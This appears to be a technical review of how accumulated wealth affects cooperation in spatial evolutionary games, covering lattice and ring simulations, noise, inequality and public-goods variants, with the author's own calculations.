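For any payoffs, adding players made cooperation more likely to survive and dominate. The first few rounds decide the outcome, and a larger lattice is more likely to contain a cluster of cooperators that survives them. One such cluster can later spread to the whole lattice.

A diamond of 13 cooperators consists of one player, its four neighbours and the eight players two steps away. With the default payoffs, the central player is certain to have four cooperating neighbours in the first two rounds, whatever surrounds the diamond, and so reaches a wealth of 25. In a random half-and-half start, a given site has a 1 in 8,192 chance of being the centre of such a diamond. The table treats sites as independent, which is only approximately true (own calculation).

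| Players | Expected number of diamonds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 100,000 | 12 | More than 99% |

The diamond is only an illustration. The cluster that cooperators need may be smaller or larger, depending on T and S, and Chadefaux and Helbing do not report its size. Sheltered clusters become rarer as each player has more neighbours, so cooperation needs a larger population on more densely connected lattices.

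The population-size effect doesn't require wealth. *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) describes it for fixed stakes under copy-the-best, where the population also ends up cooperating if it starts with a small cluster that can resist defectors and grow. The effect levelled off in their example, with populations of 10,000 and 40,000 giving almost identical results. With more noise in copying, even 2,500 players were enough.

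Wealth changes which clusters can grow. A cluster that loses ground at its edge has no way to improve its position when stakes are fixed, but if stakes are weighted by wealth, it can become strong enough to expand by lasting a few rounds longer. The same payoffs can therefore lead to opposite outcomes in a small population, depending on where the first cooperators happen to be.

### Inequality

In Chadefaux and Helbing's simulation, wealth quickly became extremely unequal as cooperation spread, and a few players ended up with most of it. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which Wagner (2025), in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, defines as the average difference in wealth between all pairs of people, divided by twice the average wealth. It is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 if one person owns everything. For example, it is 0.81 if nine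 players have a wealth of 1 and a tenth has 91.

The poorer-party rule does not itself widen the gap between two cooperators. If players worth 100 and 2 cooperate at ε = 1, each gains 2, which doubles the poorer player's wealth and adds 2% to the richer player's. The inequality arises because some players have cooperating partners from the start, while others spend many rounds among defectors and gain nothing.

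The same rule has a different effect when one player's gain is another's loss. Economists and physicists who model trade call it the yard-sale rule. In the basic model, the loser of each trade pays a randomly chosen winner a fraction of the poorer trader's wealth. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) reports that nearly all the wealth then always ends up with very few traders, unless the model favours the poorer trader or redistributes wealth. In the lattice game, cooperation creates new wealth, so inequality can grow without anyone becoming poorer.

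Inequality can also shut players out of cooperation. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes a network game in which players need a minimum of resources to contribute to shared pools. When the pools pay out in proportion to contributions, persistent cooperators grow rich, while defectors who fall below the minimum can never contribute again. The Gini coefficient rises steadily as more players lose the ability to contribute. When the pools pay everyone equally, cooperation can collapse and leave everyone equally poor. In Chadefaux and Helbing's model, by contrast, even the poorest player can switch to cooperation and start earning.

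Chadefaux and Helbing think cooperation benefits when players can build on earlier success, but they warn against reading their result as a case for more inequality. Additional inequality brings diminishing benefits and could do harm. They also note that the source of wealth matters, because if people grow rich by exploiting others, imitation is likely to spread defection, at least for a time. They advise against applying the findings too literally to policy before anyone has tested more complex strategies.

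A player could cooperate until rich and then defect when the stakes are high. The players in the model can't do this deliberately, because they only copy what worked for a neighbour in the last round. The researchers leave open whether such long-term strategies could exploit the cooperation that wealth makes possible. They also suggest letting players choose how much to invest, so that a player could, for example, risk little with likely defectors.

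### What the simulations leave unexplained

The paper describes why rich clusters can compete with defectors, but it has no theory to predict how large a lead in wealth the cooperators need, or at which payoffs they start gaining ground instead of losing it.

It is also unclear why late defectors do not spread. A player that switches to defection at random keeps its wealth, W. If it stands among equally rich cooperators, it gains 8W with the default payoffs, while no cooperator nearby gains more than 4W. All four of its neighbours should therefore copy it in the next round (own calculation). Yet Chadefaux and Helbing report that the share of cooperators approaches 100%, even though a new defector can appear in every round. Differences in wealth between nearby cooperators may limit the spread of defection, but the paper does not examine this.

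The model also has almost no noise, since players copy without error apart from that one random switch per round. On a lattice with fixed stakes, this copy-the-best rule is the most favourable to cooperation. Of the five rules that Roca and colleagues compared in 2008, it was the only one that clearly increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. So the 2010 simulations can't show whether wealth would also help players who sometimes copy a less successful neighbour.

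But noise can also help cooperation. Roca and colleagues (2009) mixed copy-the-best with a noisier rule, under which players pick a random neighbour and, even if it did better, copy it only some of the time. For one prisoner's dilemma with fixed stakes (T = 1.1 and S = −0.7), each rule alone led to complete defection, but a wide range of mixtures led to almost complete cooperation. Under copy-the-best alone, the straight edges of clusters froze. The noisier rule made these edges uneven, and defectors at the uneven spots then switched to cooperation.

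Lee and colleagues add noisy copying to the 2010 model and treat the original as the noise-free limit of their own. They derive the conditions for the reversal on a ring.

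## Why does the boundary stop retreating and turn back?

On a ring, an unbroken block of cooperators can grow or shrink only at its two ends. Lee and colleagues simulated a ring of 4,000 players that began with such a block on half the sites. At c = 0.68, well above the limit of 1/2 that holds without wealth, both ends moved inwards at first. They then slowed, stalled, and moved outwards until everyone cooperated. They reversed because a wealth difference builds up wherever the boundary stays for a while, and a large enough difference favours cooperators.

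### The ring without wealth

Suppose cooperators occupy the sites up to x and defectors the sites from x + 1 onwards. On each player's turn, its two neighbours compete to pass their strategy to it. Only the last cooperator and the first defector have one cooperating and one defecting neighbour, so only these two can switch.

At the last cooperator's turn, the cooperator behind it has two cooperating partners and earns 2(1 − c), while the defector in front exploits one cooperator and earns 1. The player is more likely to keep cooperating if 2(1 − c) > 1, or c < 1/2. The same limit applies at the first defector's turn, because its cooperating neighbour earns 1 − c from one partner and loses c to the other, for a total of 1 − 2c, while its defecting neighbour earns nothing.

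Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary games on cycles*, derived exact conditions for rings without wealth under weak selection. With N players, death-birth updating favours cooperators if the benefit is more than 2 + 4/(N − 4) times the cost, which means c < 0.44 for 20 players and c < 1/2 for a very large ring. They attribute this result to the players one place behind the boundary on each side. The cooperator in that position always earns more than the defector, and death-birth updating includes both in the competition.

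The limit depends on the update rule, as it does on other networks. On a large ring, it falls to 1/4 if a player can also keep its own strategy. If selection acts on who reproduces, cooperators never have the advantage, because then only the two players at the boundary matter.

### Switching probabilities with wealth

Under the poorer-party rule, each payoff is multiplied by ε times the wealth of the poorer partner. Lee and colleagues define the wealth gradient, w, as a site's wealth divided by that of the next site towards the defectors. They assume that wealth never increases towards the defectors and that w is the same at the boundary and one site behind it.

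The table gives the payoffs of the two competing neighbours, divided by the wealth of the player whose turn it is.

| Player whose turn it is | Cooperating neighbour | Defecting neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Last cooperator | ε(1 − c)(1 + w) | ε/w |
| First defector | ε[(1 − c)w − c] | 0 |

A larger w helps cooperators in both rows by raising the payoffs of the cooperating neighbours and lowering the payoff of the exploiting defector, whose own low wealth limits the stake.

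The boundary advances if the first defector switches to cooperation, which happens with probability

P_C = 1 / (1 + e^(−βε[(1 − c)w − c]))

It retreats if the last cooperator switches to defection, which happens with probability

P_D = 1 / (1 + e^(βε[(1 − c)(1 + w) − 1/w]))

The two probabilities are equal when the expressions in square brackets add up to zero. Multiplying that condition by w and factorising gives

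(w + 1) × (2(1 − c)w − 1) = 0

Since w is positive, the only solution is w = 1/(2(1 − c)). Cooperators tend to advance when w is above this threshold and to retreat when it is below. The threshold is 1 at c = 0.5, 1.25 at c = 0.6, 2.5 at c = 0.8 and 5 at c = 0.9. It does not depend on β or ε, although both affect whether the boundary reaches it.

Only the ratio w appears in these formulas because Lee and colleagues divide payoffs by the wealth of the player who is copying. Without the division, copying would become far less noisy as players grew richer. At c = 0.6 and ε = 0.01, a player surrounded by cooperators multiplies its wealth by about 5 × 10^13 in 1,000 steps (own calculation).

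The threshold also depends on the update rule. If the last cooperator and the first defector compared payoffs directly, the cooperator would earn more only if w exceeded (1 + c)/(1 − c). At c = 0.6, the threshold would be 4 instead of 1.25 (own calculation). Lee and colleagues leave other update rules, such as selection on who reproduces, for future work.

### How time at the boundary builds up the ratio

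In this model, each pair of neighbours plays four games per step, one during each player's turn in which either of the pair is competing. A cooperator between two cooperators therefore plays eight games per step. If its partners are as rich as it is, its wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 8ε(1 − c) per step, while a defector surrounded by defectors gains nothing.

Because wealth stays with the site, what matters is how long each site has cooperated. If one site has cooperated for B steps longer than the next, the ratio between them is approximately

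w ≈ [1 + 8ε(1 − c)]^B

The difference B grows by one in each step that the boundary spends between the two sites. Lee and colleagues call B the boundary's occupation time. They report that the formula reproduces the simulated wealth profile well, even though it leaves out gains from exploiting cooperators and losses to defectors.

The figures in this paragraph are our own calculations for c = 0.6, ε = 0.01 and β = 100. When everyone is equally rich, P_C is about 0.45 and P_D about 0.55, so cooperators retreat. A persistent cooperator's wealth grows by 3.2% per step, so after about seven steps of occupation it reaches the threshold of w = 1.25, where P_C and P_D are both about 0.475.

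With these probabilities, a retreating boundary moves back an average of 0.1 sites per step, so it spends about ten steps at each site. Stopping the retreat takes only seven steps, so at c = 0.6 the cooperators' retreat is slow enough to stop.

At c = 0.68, the threshold rises to about 1.56 and growth falls to 2.56% per step, so reaching the threshold takes about 18 steps, but at equal wealth the boundary spends only 5.6 steps at each site. Cooperators can still recover because even a small rise in w slows the retreat, which gives w more time to rise.

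### The equation for a steady retreat

To find out when this feedback is strong enough, Lee and colleagues ask whether the boundary could keep retreating at a constant speed. It would then spend 1/(P_D − P_C) steps at each site, and w would have to satisfy

w = [1 + 8ε(1 − c)]^(1/(P_D − P_C))

The wealth ratio w appears on both sides of the equation because P_C and P_D depend on it. A steady retreat is therefore possible only if it produces the same w that it requires.

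One way to solve the equation is to start with w = 1, calculate the number of steps per site, and put the resulting w back into the formula. The table shows this calculation for two costs, with ε = 0.01 and β = 100 (own calculation). The rounds in the table are steps of the calculation, not of the game.

| Round | w at c = 0.68 | Steps per site | w at c = 0.75 | Steps per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
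| 1 | 1.00 | 5.6 | 1.00 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 8.2 | 1.08 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 10.4 | 1.10 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 13.6 | 1.10 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 24.4 | 1.10 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 1.85 | No retreat | 1.10 | 4.7 |

At c = 0.75, w settles at 1.10, far below the threshold of 2, and defectors keep advancing. At c = 0.68, w never settles and soon passes 1.56, so the boundary cannot retreat permanently.

The critical cost between these two cases is c ≈ 0.695. Above it, the equation has two solutions. The lower one is stable because small disturbances of w die out. The upper one is a tipping point. If w exceeded it, the slowdown would reinforce itself.

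| c | Stable solution | Tipping point | Threshold for advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.06 | 2.37 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| 0.70 | 1.21 | 1.38 | 1.67 |
| 0.6954 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| Slightly lower | None | None | 1.64 |

As c falls, the two solutions approach each other, merge and disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation (own calculation, except for the critical cost). This is why the outcome changes so abruptly. Just above the critical cost, w stays at about 1.28, but just below it the solutions no longer exist, so w rises to about 1.64, where cooperators stop losing ground.

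The simulations are consistent with this explanation. Above the critical cost, the final ratio at the boundary is close to the stable solution, and below it, the final ratio is slightly above the threshold. Lee and colleagues also tracked the boundary's average speed, which was positive throughout at c = 0.4 and negative throughout at c = 0.8. At c = 0.6 and c = 0.68, it started negative and later became positive.

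### What stalling looks like

Near the threshold, advances and retreats are almost equally likely, so the boundary moves like a random walk. The number of sites such a walk covers grows as the square root of the elapsed time, and so does the number of times it visits each site. In the simulations, occupation time grew approximately as time to the power 0.44 at c = 0.6 and 0.48 at c = 0.68, close to the expected 0.5. Since w grows exponentially with occupation time, it soon exceeds the threshold. Above the critical cost, occupation time levels off at a small value.

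When cooperators advance, the boundary reaches sites where the wealth ratio may still be too low. If it is, the boundary stays there until the ratio has risen enough, then moves on. This explains why the final ratio is only slightly above the threshold, even though persistent cooperators keep getting richer.

The process creates a steep wealth profile. Players who have always cooperated grow exponentially richer, while players who have always defected stay at a wealth of about 1. Between them, wealth falls exponentially with distance from the persistent cooperators. The distribution approaches one in which about as many players have wealth between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100.

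### The payoffs left out of the approximation

The occupation-time formula leaves out the games between cooperators and defectors, which take place where the wealth ratio matters. The following count for one step includes them (own calculation). The first defector plays four games with the last cooperator and gains a fraction 4ε of its own wealth. The last cooperator gains 4ε(1 − c) from the cooperator behind it and loses 4εc/w to the defector, both as fractions of its own wealth.

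The defector's gain is always larger, so if the boundary does not move, w falls by a fraction of about 4εc(1 + 1/w) per step. The occupation-time formula instead gives a rise of 8ε(1 − c).

The two results are consistent if the boundary moves back and forth. The table shows how the wealth ratio of two adjacent sites, the left one nearer the cooperators, changes over one step for each position of the boundary.

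| Position of the boundary | Change in the ratio | At c = 0.6, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two sites | −4εc(1 + 1/w) | −4.8% |
| One site to the left, so both defect | +4ε | +4.0% |
| One site to the right, so both cooperate | +4ε/w | +4.0% |
| **Sum** | **+4ε(1 − c)(1 + 1/w)** | **+3.2%** |

The left site gains wealth relative to the right site when the boundary is one site to the left, because the left site then exploits a cooperator, and also when the boundary is one site to the right, because a defector then exploits the right site, which is a cooperator. If the boundary spends equal time in all three positions, these gains outweigh the loss in the middle position, and at w = 1 the net gain is exactly the 3.2% that the formula predicts.

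At higher w, the sum is somewhat smaller than the formula's value. Counting all payoffs raises the number of steps of occupation needed to reach the threshold from about 7 to between 7 and 8 at c = 0.6, and from 18 to 19 or 20 at c = 0.68. The omission therefore hardly matters at β = 100, where the boundary is almost always moving back and forth. The simulations also include all payoffs, and their critical costs agree well with the theory.

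The omission matters much more for the argument about copying without noise. In that limit, the first defector switches only if w exceeds c/(1 − c), and the last cooperator keeps cooperating only if w(1 + w) exceeds 1/(1 − c). For c above 1/2, the first condition requires a higher w than the second, so the boundary stands still when w is between the two thresholds. Lee and colleagues argue that w then grows exponentially until the defector switches, and from this they estimate the critical cost at about 1/2 + 3ε, or 0.53 for ε = 0.01.

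When c = 0.52, the paper's formula gives w ≈ 1.038 after one step of retreat, which is enough to stop the retreat but less than the 1.083 needed for an advance. According to the formula, two more steps would raise w above 1.083. With all payoffs included, however, one step at a standstill lowers w to about 1.00, and the defector never switches while the boundary stays still (own calculation).

The published argument therefore doesn't show that cooperators win on a ring below c = 0.53 when copying is noise-free. They might still win in a different way, because the ratio one site behind a stationary boundary rises, so if the boundary retreated by one site, it could turn back there. Only simulations that include all payoffs can determine whether they do win.

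A second weakness of the 0.53 figure is its assumption that a retreating boundary moves one site per step. Players update one after another in random order, so a cooperator whose neighbour has just switched to defection may still update and defect in the same step. Without noise, the boundary would retreat by 1.72 sites per step on average, which lowers the estimate to about 0.52 even if the rest of the argument is correct (own calculation). Lee and colleagues state that they neglect such multiple moves.

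This is consistent with the noiseless simulations of Chadefaux and Helbing, which used a square lattice. On that lattice, a cooperator on a straight boundary has three cooperating neighbours instead of one. In the donation game with equal wealth, it earns more than the defector opposite if c < 1/2, so w can grow even where the boundary does not move.

### Why noise helps on a ring

Noise brings P_C and P_D closer to 1/2 and therefore closer to each other. The boundary moves back and forth more but makes less progress in either direction, so it spends more time at each site. At c = 0.68 with equal wealth, a retreating boundary spends about 1.1 steps at each site when β is 1,000, 5.6 when β is 100 and 56 when β is 10 (own calculation). The occupation time needed to reach the threshold is 18 steps in all three cases. As expected, the critical cost rises as β falls in the simulations.

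On other networks, noise usually also harms cooperation, because it breaks up clusters and exposes more cooperators to defectors. This can't happen to an unbroken block of cooperators on a ring, because a player whose two neighbours both cooperate can only copy cooperation. Mistakes are therefore possible only at the two ends of the block.

The size of the stake, ε, has little effect on w when βε is small. The boundary's speed is then proportional to βε, and wealth grows at a rate proportional to ε. Halving ε doubles the time the boundary spends at each site but halves the growth per step, so w stays the same (own calculation). Lee and colleagues found qualitatively the same results with ε = 0.001 as with ε = 0.01. Without noise, the two effects don't cancel, since Lee and colleagues' estimate of 1/2 + 3ε approaches 1/2 as the stake shrinks.

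According to the theory, the critical cost approaches 1 as β approaches 0, so cooperators could win at almost any cost if copying were noisy enough. At β = 0 itself, however, payoffs have no effect and chance alone decides the outcome. For β = 0.1, the theory gives a critical cost of about 0.993. The threshold for w is then about 76, and reaching it takes more than 8,000 steps of occupation. A boundary that moves at random would need on the order of 100 million steps to accumulate that much occupation and would typically stray about 10,000 sites from its starting point (own calculation). The advantage of very noisy copying therefore exists only in very large, long-lived populations.

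Kim and Son (2026), in *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation*, found that fluctuations can benefit cooperators in another one-dimensional model, which has empty sites but no accumulated wealth. The noise in their model affects environmental quality, not copying. When this noise varied from step to step, cooperators prevailed over a wider range of conditions, but the population also died out over a wider range. Permanent differences between sites had little effect. Because the mechanism is different, the result does not confirm the role of wealth, but it also shows that noise over time can have effects that fixed differences do not.

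### Why two dimensions have an optimum

On a square lattice, Lee and colleagues again saw cooperation decline and then recover, for example at c = 0.45. Without wealth, the critical cost approaches 1/4 as copying becomes very noisy. Wealth weighting raised the critical cost at every noise level they show, and raised it more when copying was noisier.

But on a square lattice, noise can break a cluster apart. It lets defectors into the cluster's edge and cuts off small groups of cooperators, which may die out before they have built up enough wealth to expand. In simulation snapshots at β = 10, 100 and 1,000, this fragmentation becomes more frequent and severe as noise increases. For ε = 0.01, the critical cost is highest at an intermediate noise level (β ≈ 3,000), because with less noise the boundary spends too little time at each site, and more noise destroys the clusters.

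This optimum lies at a low noise level. If all players are equally rich and two neighbours compete, a lead of a tenth of one full benefit gives the higher earner a 95% chance of winning at β = 3,000, but only a 52% chance at β = 100 (own calculation). Noise therefore promotes cooperation over a much narrower range of noise levels on a square lattice than on a ring.

An intermediate noise level can be optimal even without wealth, as Szolnoki and colleagues found for groups of two. Whether this happens depends on the network. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that on lattices made up of connected triangles, cooperators survive even in the limit of no noise. In Lee and colleagues' model, the critical cost without wealth only falls as noise increases, so the optimum there does depend on wealth.

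These models fix the noise level, but players might also learn how carefully to copy. In *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó, 2009), players copy a neighbour's noise level as well as its strategy. Where cooperators and defectors coexisted, the whole population settled on a single noise level close to the one that gave the most cooperation. The stakes in that model were fixed. With wealth weighting, players might not settle on the best level, because a wandering boundary becomes beneficial only after wealth has accumulated.

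### Why small populations fail

Cooperators always lose ground at first when c is above 1/2, so a cluster must be large enough to survive until the boundary turns. Lee and colleagues found that the critical cost rises with the number of players on both the ring and the square lattice. Without wealth, the limit in their model is 1/2 for any population size.

A rough estimate for c = 0.68 (own calculation) suggests that most blocks of 20 cooperators would die out before their boundaries could turn back. If both ends retreated at their initial speed, such a block would disappear in about 56 steps. A boundary that moves at random needs about 500 steps to spend 18 of them at one site, and in that time it typically strays more than 20 sites. A block of 2,000, as in the simulated ring of 4,000 players, has plenty of room to retreat.

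Even without wealth, a strategy can die out by chance on a small lattice. Wealth weighting makes this more harmful to cooperators, because early bad luck can eliminate a cluster that would have won if it had lasted longer.

In Chadefaux and Helbing's simulations, by contrast, size mattered because suitable clusters had to arise by chance. The ring simulation starts with a large block in place, so it shows that such a block can recover and expand at high costs, but not how often one would form from a random start. On a ring where each player cooperates with probability 1/2, the average run of cooperators is two players long, and a given site has less than a one-in-a-million chance of starting a run of 20 or more (own calculation).

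## Does the advantage survive in public-goods groups and under other rules for the stakes?

On the ring, cooperators won because they were richer than defectors and the poorer player's wealth set the stakes of each game. Neither condition has to hold. Some defectors can be rich, because players may start with unequal wealth and a site that defects after cooperating for a long time keeps what it earned. Lee and colleagues also leave open what happens if a player's own wealth, or its partner's, sets the size of its payoffs.

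### Rich defectors

Suppose c is 0.2, a cost at which cooperators persist easily when everyone is equally wealthy. On the ring, each cooperator has wealth 1 and each defector has wealth 3. At the last cooperator's turn, the cooperator behind it earns 0.8 from each of two partners, while the defector in front exploits one cooperator. The table omits the stake fraction ε, which multiplies every entry (own calculation).

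| Wealth that multiplies a player's payoff | Cooperating neighbour earns | Defecting neighbour earns |
|---|---|---|
| The poorer player's | 1.6 | 1 |
| The player's own | 1.6 | 3 |
| The partner's | 1.6 | 1 |

Under the poorer-party rule, the defector's extra wealth doesn't help it because the cooperator it exploits is poor. If the defector's own wealth sets its payoff instead, it wins the comparison by a wide margin. Once defectors are more than twice as rich as cooperators, cooperators lose this comparison however low the cost of cooperation is, because a cooperator with wealth 1 can receive at most 2 from its two partners.

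The first defector still has a reason to switch to cooperation, because its cooperating neighbour earns 0.6 and its defecting neighbour earns nothing. But dividing payoffs by the copier's wealth, as Lee and colleagues do, reduces this lead to 0.2. When the last cooperator chooses whether to switch, defectors lead by 1.4, so cooperators tend to lose ground at the boundary.

Each rule also implies different effects of cooperation. When the stakes depend on a player's own wealth, the same favour is worth three times as much to a recipient who is three times as rich. When they depend on the partner's wealth, helping a rich partner can cost more than the cooperator owns. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.2, for example, a cooperator worth 1 pays 2 to help a partner worth 1,000. The poorer-party rule prevents such debts.

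### Rich cooperators under the same rules

If cooperators are richer than defectors, all three rules can help them, but how much richer they must be depends on the rule. The next table gives the wealth ratio w above which cooperators tend to advance on the ring, again assuming that w is the same at the boundary and just behind it (own calculation).

| Wealth that counts | Threshold for w | c = 0.6 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.8 |
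|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poorer player's | 1/(2(1 − c)) | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| The player's own | 1/√(3 − 4c) | 1.29 | 2.24 | None |
| The partner's | √(c/(1 − c)) | 1.22 | 1.53 | 2.00 |

When a player's own wealth sets the stakes, no lead is large enough once c reaches 3/4. A rich cooperator at the boundary pays a cost proportional to its own wealth, even when it helps a poor defector. When c is above 1/2, this cost exceeds what it earns from the cooperator behind it, so it loses more as it gets richer, which gives the neighboring defector less reason to copy it.

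With β = 100 and ε = 0.01, Lee and colleagues' equation for a steady retreat gives a critical cost of about 0.695 under the poorer-party rule, 0.694 if the partner's wealth counts and 0.677 if the player's own wealth counts (own calculation). So if everyone starts equally rich, the choice of rule hardly changes the outcome at this noise level.

The difference grows as copying becomes noisier. The theoretical critical cost then approaches 1 under the poorer-party rule, but it can't exceed 3/4 if a player's own wealth counts, however long the boundary stalls. The ring result is therefore fairly robust to the stake rule, as long as defectors don't start out richer and the cost is moderate.

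### From pairs to groups

In a group, contributions go into a common pool, so a rich cooperator can't restrict the benefit of its contribution to one partner at a time. Take a group of five with r = 4, in which one cooperator has a wealth of 100 and four defectors have a wealth of 1 each. The cooperator contributes 10% of its wealth, and these 10 units become 40, which are split equally among the five members. The cooperator loses 2 units overall, while each defector gains 8, or eight times its wealth (own calculation).

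After this single round, the cooperator is about 11 times as rich as each defector instead of 100 times. The pool sharply reduces the wealth difference that protects cooperators in the two-player game.

Suppose instead that nobody may contribute more than 10% of the poorest member's wealth. The cooperator then contributes 0.1, loses 0.02, and gives each defector 0.08. This cap is the closest equivalent of the poorer-party rule, and it keeps the damage small. But it also limits how much rich cooperators gain from one another. If four members worth 100 cooperate and one member worth 1 defects, each cooperator gains 0.22 with the cap and 22 without it.

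Pairwise games avoid this problem because each pair has its own stake. On a square lattice, a cooperator on a straight boundary plays three of its four pairwise games with other cooperators, and these games keep their full stakes. In the public-goods game, it belongs to five groups, and only the one centred on the cooperator behind it has no defectors.

That one group can still be enough. The table below compares neighbouring cooperators and defectors, assuming all cooperators are w times as rich as all defectors and each member contributes the same fraction of the relevant wealth (own calculation).

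| Wealth ratio w | r needed on a straight boundary, with cap | r needed at a corner, with cap | Without cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | 5 | 2.27 and 5 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 3 | 2.27 and 5 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 2 | 2.27 and 5 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 2.27 and 5 |

With the cap, the edge cooperator earns more than the defector opposite it if r exceeds (4 + w)/(1.2 + w), and the corner cooperator earns more than the defector beside it if r exceeds 1 + 4/w. At r = 3, where cooperators normally die out, a wealth ratio w above 2 would give them the advantage even at corners.

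Without the cap, the cooperators' wealth doesn't affect these comparisons, because defectors receive their share of every enlarged contribution and both sides' payoffs grow by the same factor. Wealth then only makes copying less noisy, unless the modeller divides payoffs by the copier's wealth.

Whether cooperators could build up the necessary lead is less certain. At r = 3, an edge cooperator's wealth at first grows faster than that of the defector opposite, but if the boundary stands still, the two growth rates become equal when w is about 1.7 (own calculation), short of the 2 needed at corners. A boundary that moves back and forth might raise w further, as it does on the ring, but only a simulation could show whether this happens before the cluster breaks up. The two-player result therefore doesn't automatically carry over to groups, and whether it carries over at all depends on who limits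 the contributions.

Most published models of wealth in public-goods games don't answer this question, because wealth has a different role in them. It determines who may enter a group, how much each member contributes, how the group divides the pool, or who wins a fight.

### Wealth as a condition for entry

In Chen and Szolnoki's model, players on a 100×100 lattice start with a wealth of 50 and can join a public-goods group only while their wealth is at or above a threshold, usually 0. Those who qualify take part with probability p and pay an entry fee g for each group, whether they cooperate or not. Cooperators also contribute 1 unit. The multiplication factor is 3, and only the participants share the pool.

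Occasional participation helps cooperators even without the wealth threshold, because it makes groups smaller. With r = 3, a cooperator gets back 0.6 of its own unit in a group of five, 1 in a group of three and 1.5 in a group of two. In a population where everyone can meet everyone, cooperation therefore takes over if p is below a critical value p*, which satisfies

(r/5) × [1 − (1 − p*)^5] = p*

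For r = 3, the solution is about 0.59. Chen and Szolnoki found a limit of 0.6 on the lattice, so the lattice gave cooperators hardly any extra help.

With the wealth threshold, cooperators could also survive when p was between 0.6 and 0.9, provided that the fee was neither too low nor too high. At p = 0.7, the researchers compared three fees:

- With a fee of 0.1, defectors stayed in the game long enough to eliminate the cooperators. Afterwards they had nobody to exploit, and the fee slowly used up their wealth.
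- With a fee of 1, defectors lost their right to play much sooner. Cooperators at the edges of clusters lost it too, but they then formed a shield between the defectors and the richer cooperators in the interior. In the end, only cooperators remained.
- With a fee of 2, even cooperators inside clusters couldn't stay above the threshold. Once nobody could play, payoffs no longer mattered, and chance decided which strategy took over.

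The fee determines how long a defector can last without cooperators to exploit. If p is 0.7, a defector pays an average of 3.5 per round when the fee is 1, so a wealth of 50 lasts about 14 rounds. With a fee of 0.1, it lasts about 143 rounds. With a fee of 2, a cooperator in a group where everyone cooperates earns 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so it can't recover any losses to defectors (own calculation).

Here, unlike on the ring, wealth helps cooperators because defectors become too poor to play. Having wealth far above the threshold doesn't raise a player's stakes. Higher starting wealth therefore weakened the effect, while a higher threshold strengthened it. If everyone always has enough to enter, the game is the same as the ordinary public-goods game.

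### Contributions that follow past earnings

Players can also use past earnings to decide where to invest. Meloni, Xia and Moreno (2018), in *Heterogeneous resource allocation can change social hierarchy in public goods games*, gave each player the same budget in every round. A cooperator divided this budget among its groups and invested more in those that had paid it well in the previous round. The share going to a group was proportional to

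e^(α × last payoff from that group)

At α = 0, the cooperator splits its budget equally among its groups. If it belongs to two groups and one gave it a payoff 1 unit higher than the other, that group receives 73% of the budget at α = 1 and 95% at α = 3 (own calculation).

In networks of 10,000 players where a few hubs had many links, cooperation appeared at lower values of r as α rose. At r = 4 and α of 3 or more, almost every player put most of its budget into a single group. Small groups of only cooperators, usually centred on players with few links, then produced most of the wealth. When players split their budgets equally, it took nearly 70% of the groups' centres to account for 80% of the wealth. At α = 2, it took about 24%, and the figure approached 20% as α rose further.

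Concentrating contributions keeps them away from defectors, much as the poorer-party rule limits what a rich cooperator loses to a poor defector. But players in this model don't accumulate wealth that they could invest in later rounds, so the results show the benefit of choosing where to invest rather than of being rich.

The model also makes it harder to distinguish cooperators from defectors. Meloni and colleagues point out that a member who contributes less than the average of the others lowers their payoffs. If four members contribute 1 each and r is 4, each receives 4 from the pool. If a fifth member joins and contributes 0.2, each receives only 3.36 (own calculation), so the others are worse off even though the newcomer contributes. In any model where contributions depend on wealth, a poor cooperator in a rich group can have the same effect.

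*Cumulative advantage is a double-edge sword for cooperation* (2023) studies a spatial public-goods game with a rule closer to wealth-weighted stakes. Players who earn high payoffs in one round receive larger allocations in the next. Wealth became permanently polarised, and moderate levels of cooperation became more common. The researchers say this may explain why prosocial and antisocial behaviour so often coexist.

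The outcome differs from the two-player simulations of Chadefaux and Helbing, where cooperators often took over, probably because a shared pool gives every defector in the group part of a rich cooperator's contribution. In the public-goods model, wealth became less polarised on networks where some players had more links than others, but cooperation also fell.

### Fixed differences in contributions

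Several studies fix the inequality in advance or let players copy it, which makes the effect of unequal contributions easier to isolate. Their results differ on whether the effect is good or bad.

Flores, Vainstein and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, first had all cooperators on a square lattice contribute the same amount, then varied that amount. Each player received a payoff only from the group centred on itself, so the thresholds differ from those in the game with five overlapping groups.

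| Contribution of every cooperator | r above which cooperators survive |
|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | About 4.3 |
| 1 | About 4.58 |
| 2 | About 4.8 |

Larger contributions made it harder for cooperators to survive, even though the ratio of benefits to costs stayed the same. Scaling up all payoffs makes copying less noisy, and on a square lattice, cooperators in this game do best at an intermediate noise level, which corresponds to a contribution of about 0.4. On a triangular lattice, however, larger contributions always lowered the threshold for survival.

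A population's overall wealth can affect cooperation separately from wealth differences between players. If players contribute a fixed share of their wealth and the noise level stays the same, a population that gets richer moves towards the higher thresholds in this table. A model that doesn't divide payoffs by the copier's wealth would mix the two effects.

The researchers then mixed cooperators who contributed 0.5, 1 or 2. Players who copied a cooperator also copied its contribution. Low contributors acted like defectors towards high contributors, and the high contributors formed clusters among them. But low contributors could also help high contributors survive. At r = 4.77, an isolated cluster of players contributing 2 died out among defectors, while a cluster next to players contributing 0.5 survived. Flores and colleagues call this parasitism, because the high contributors spread at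 the expense of the low contributors, who would have done better without them.

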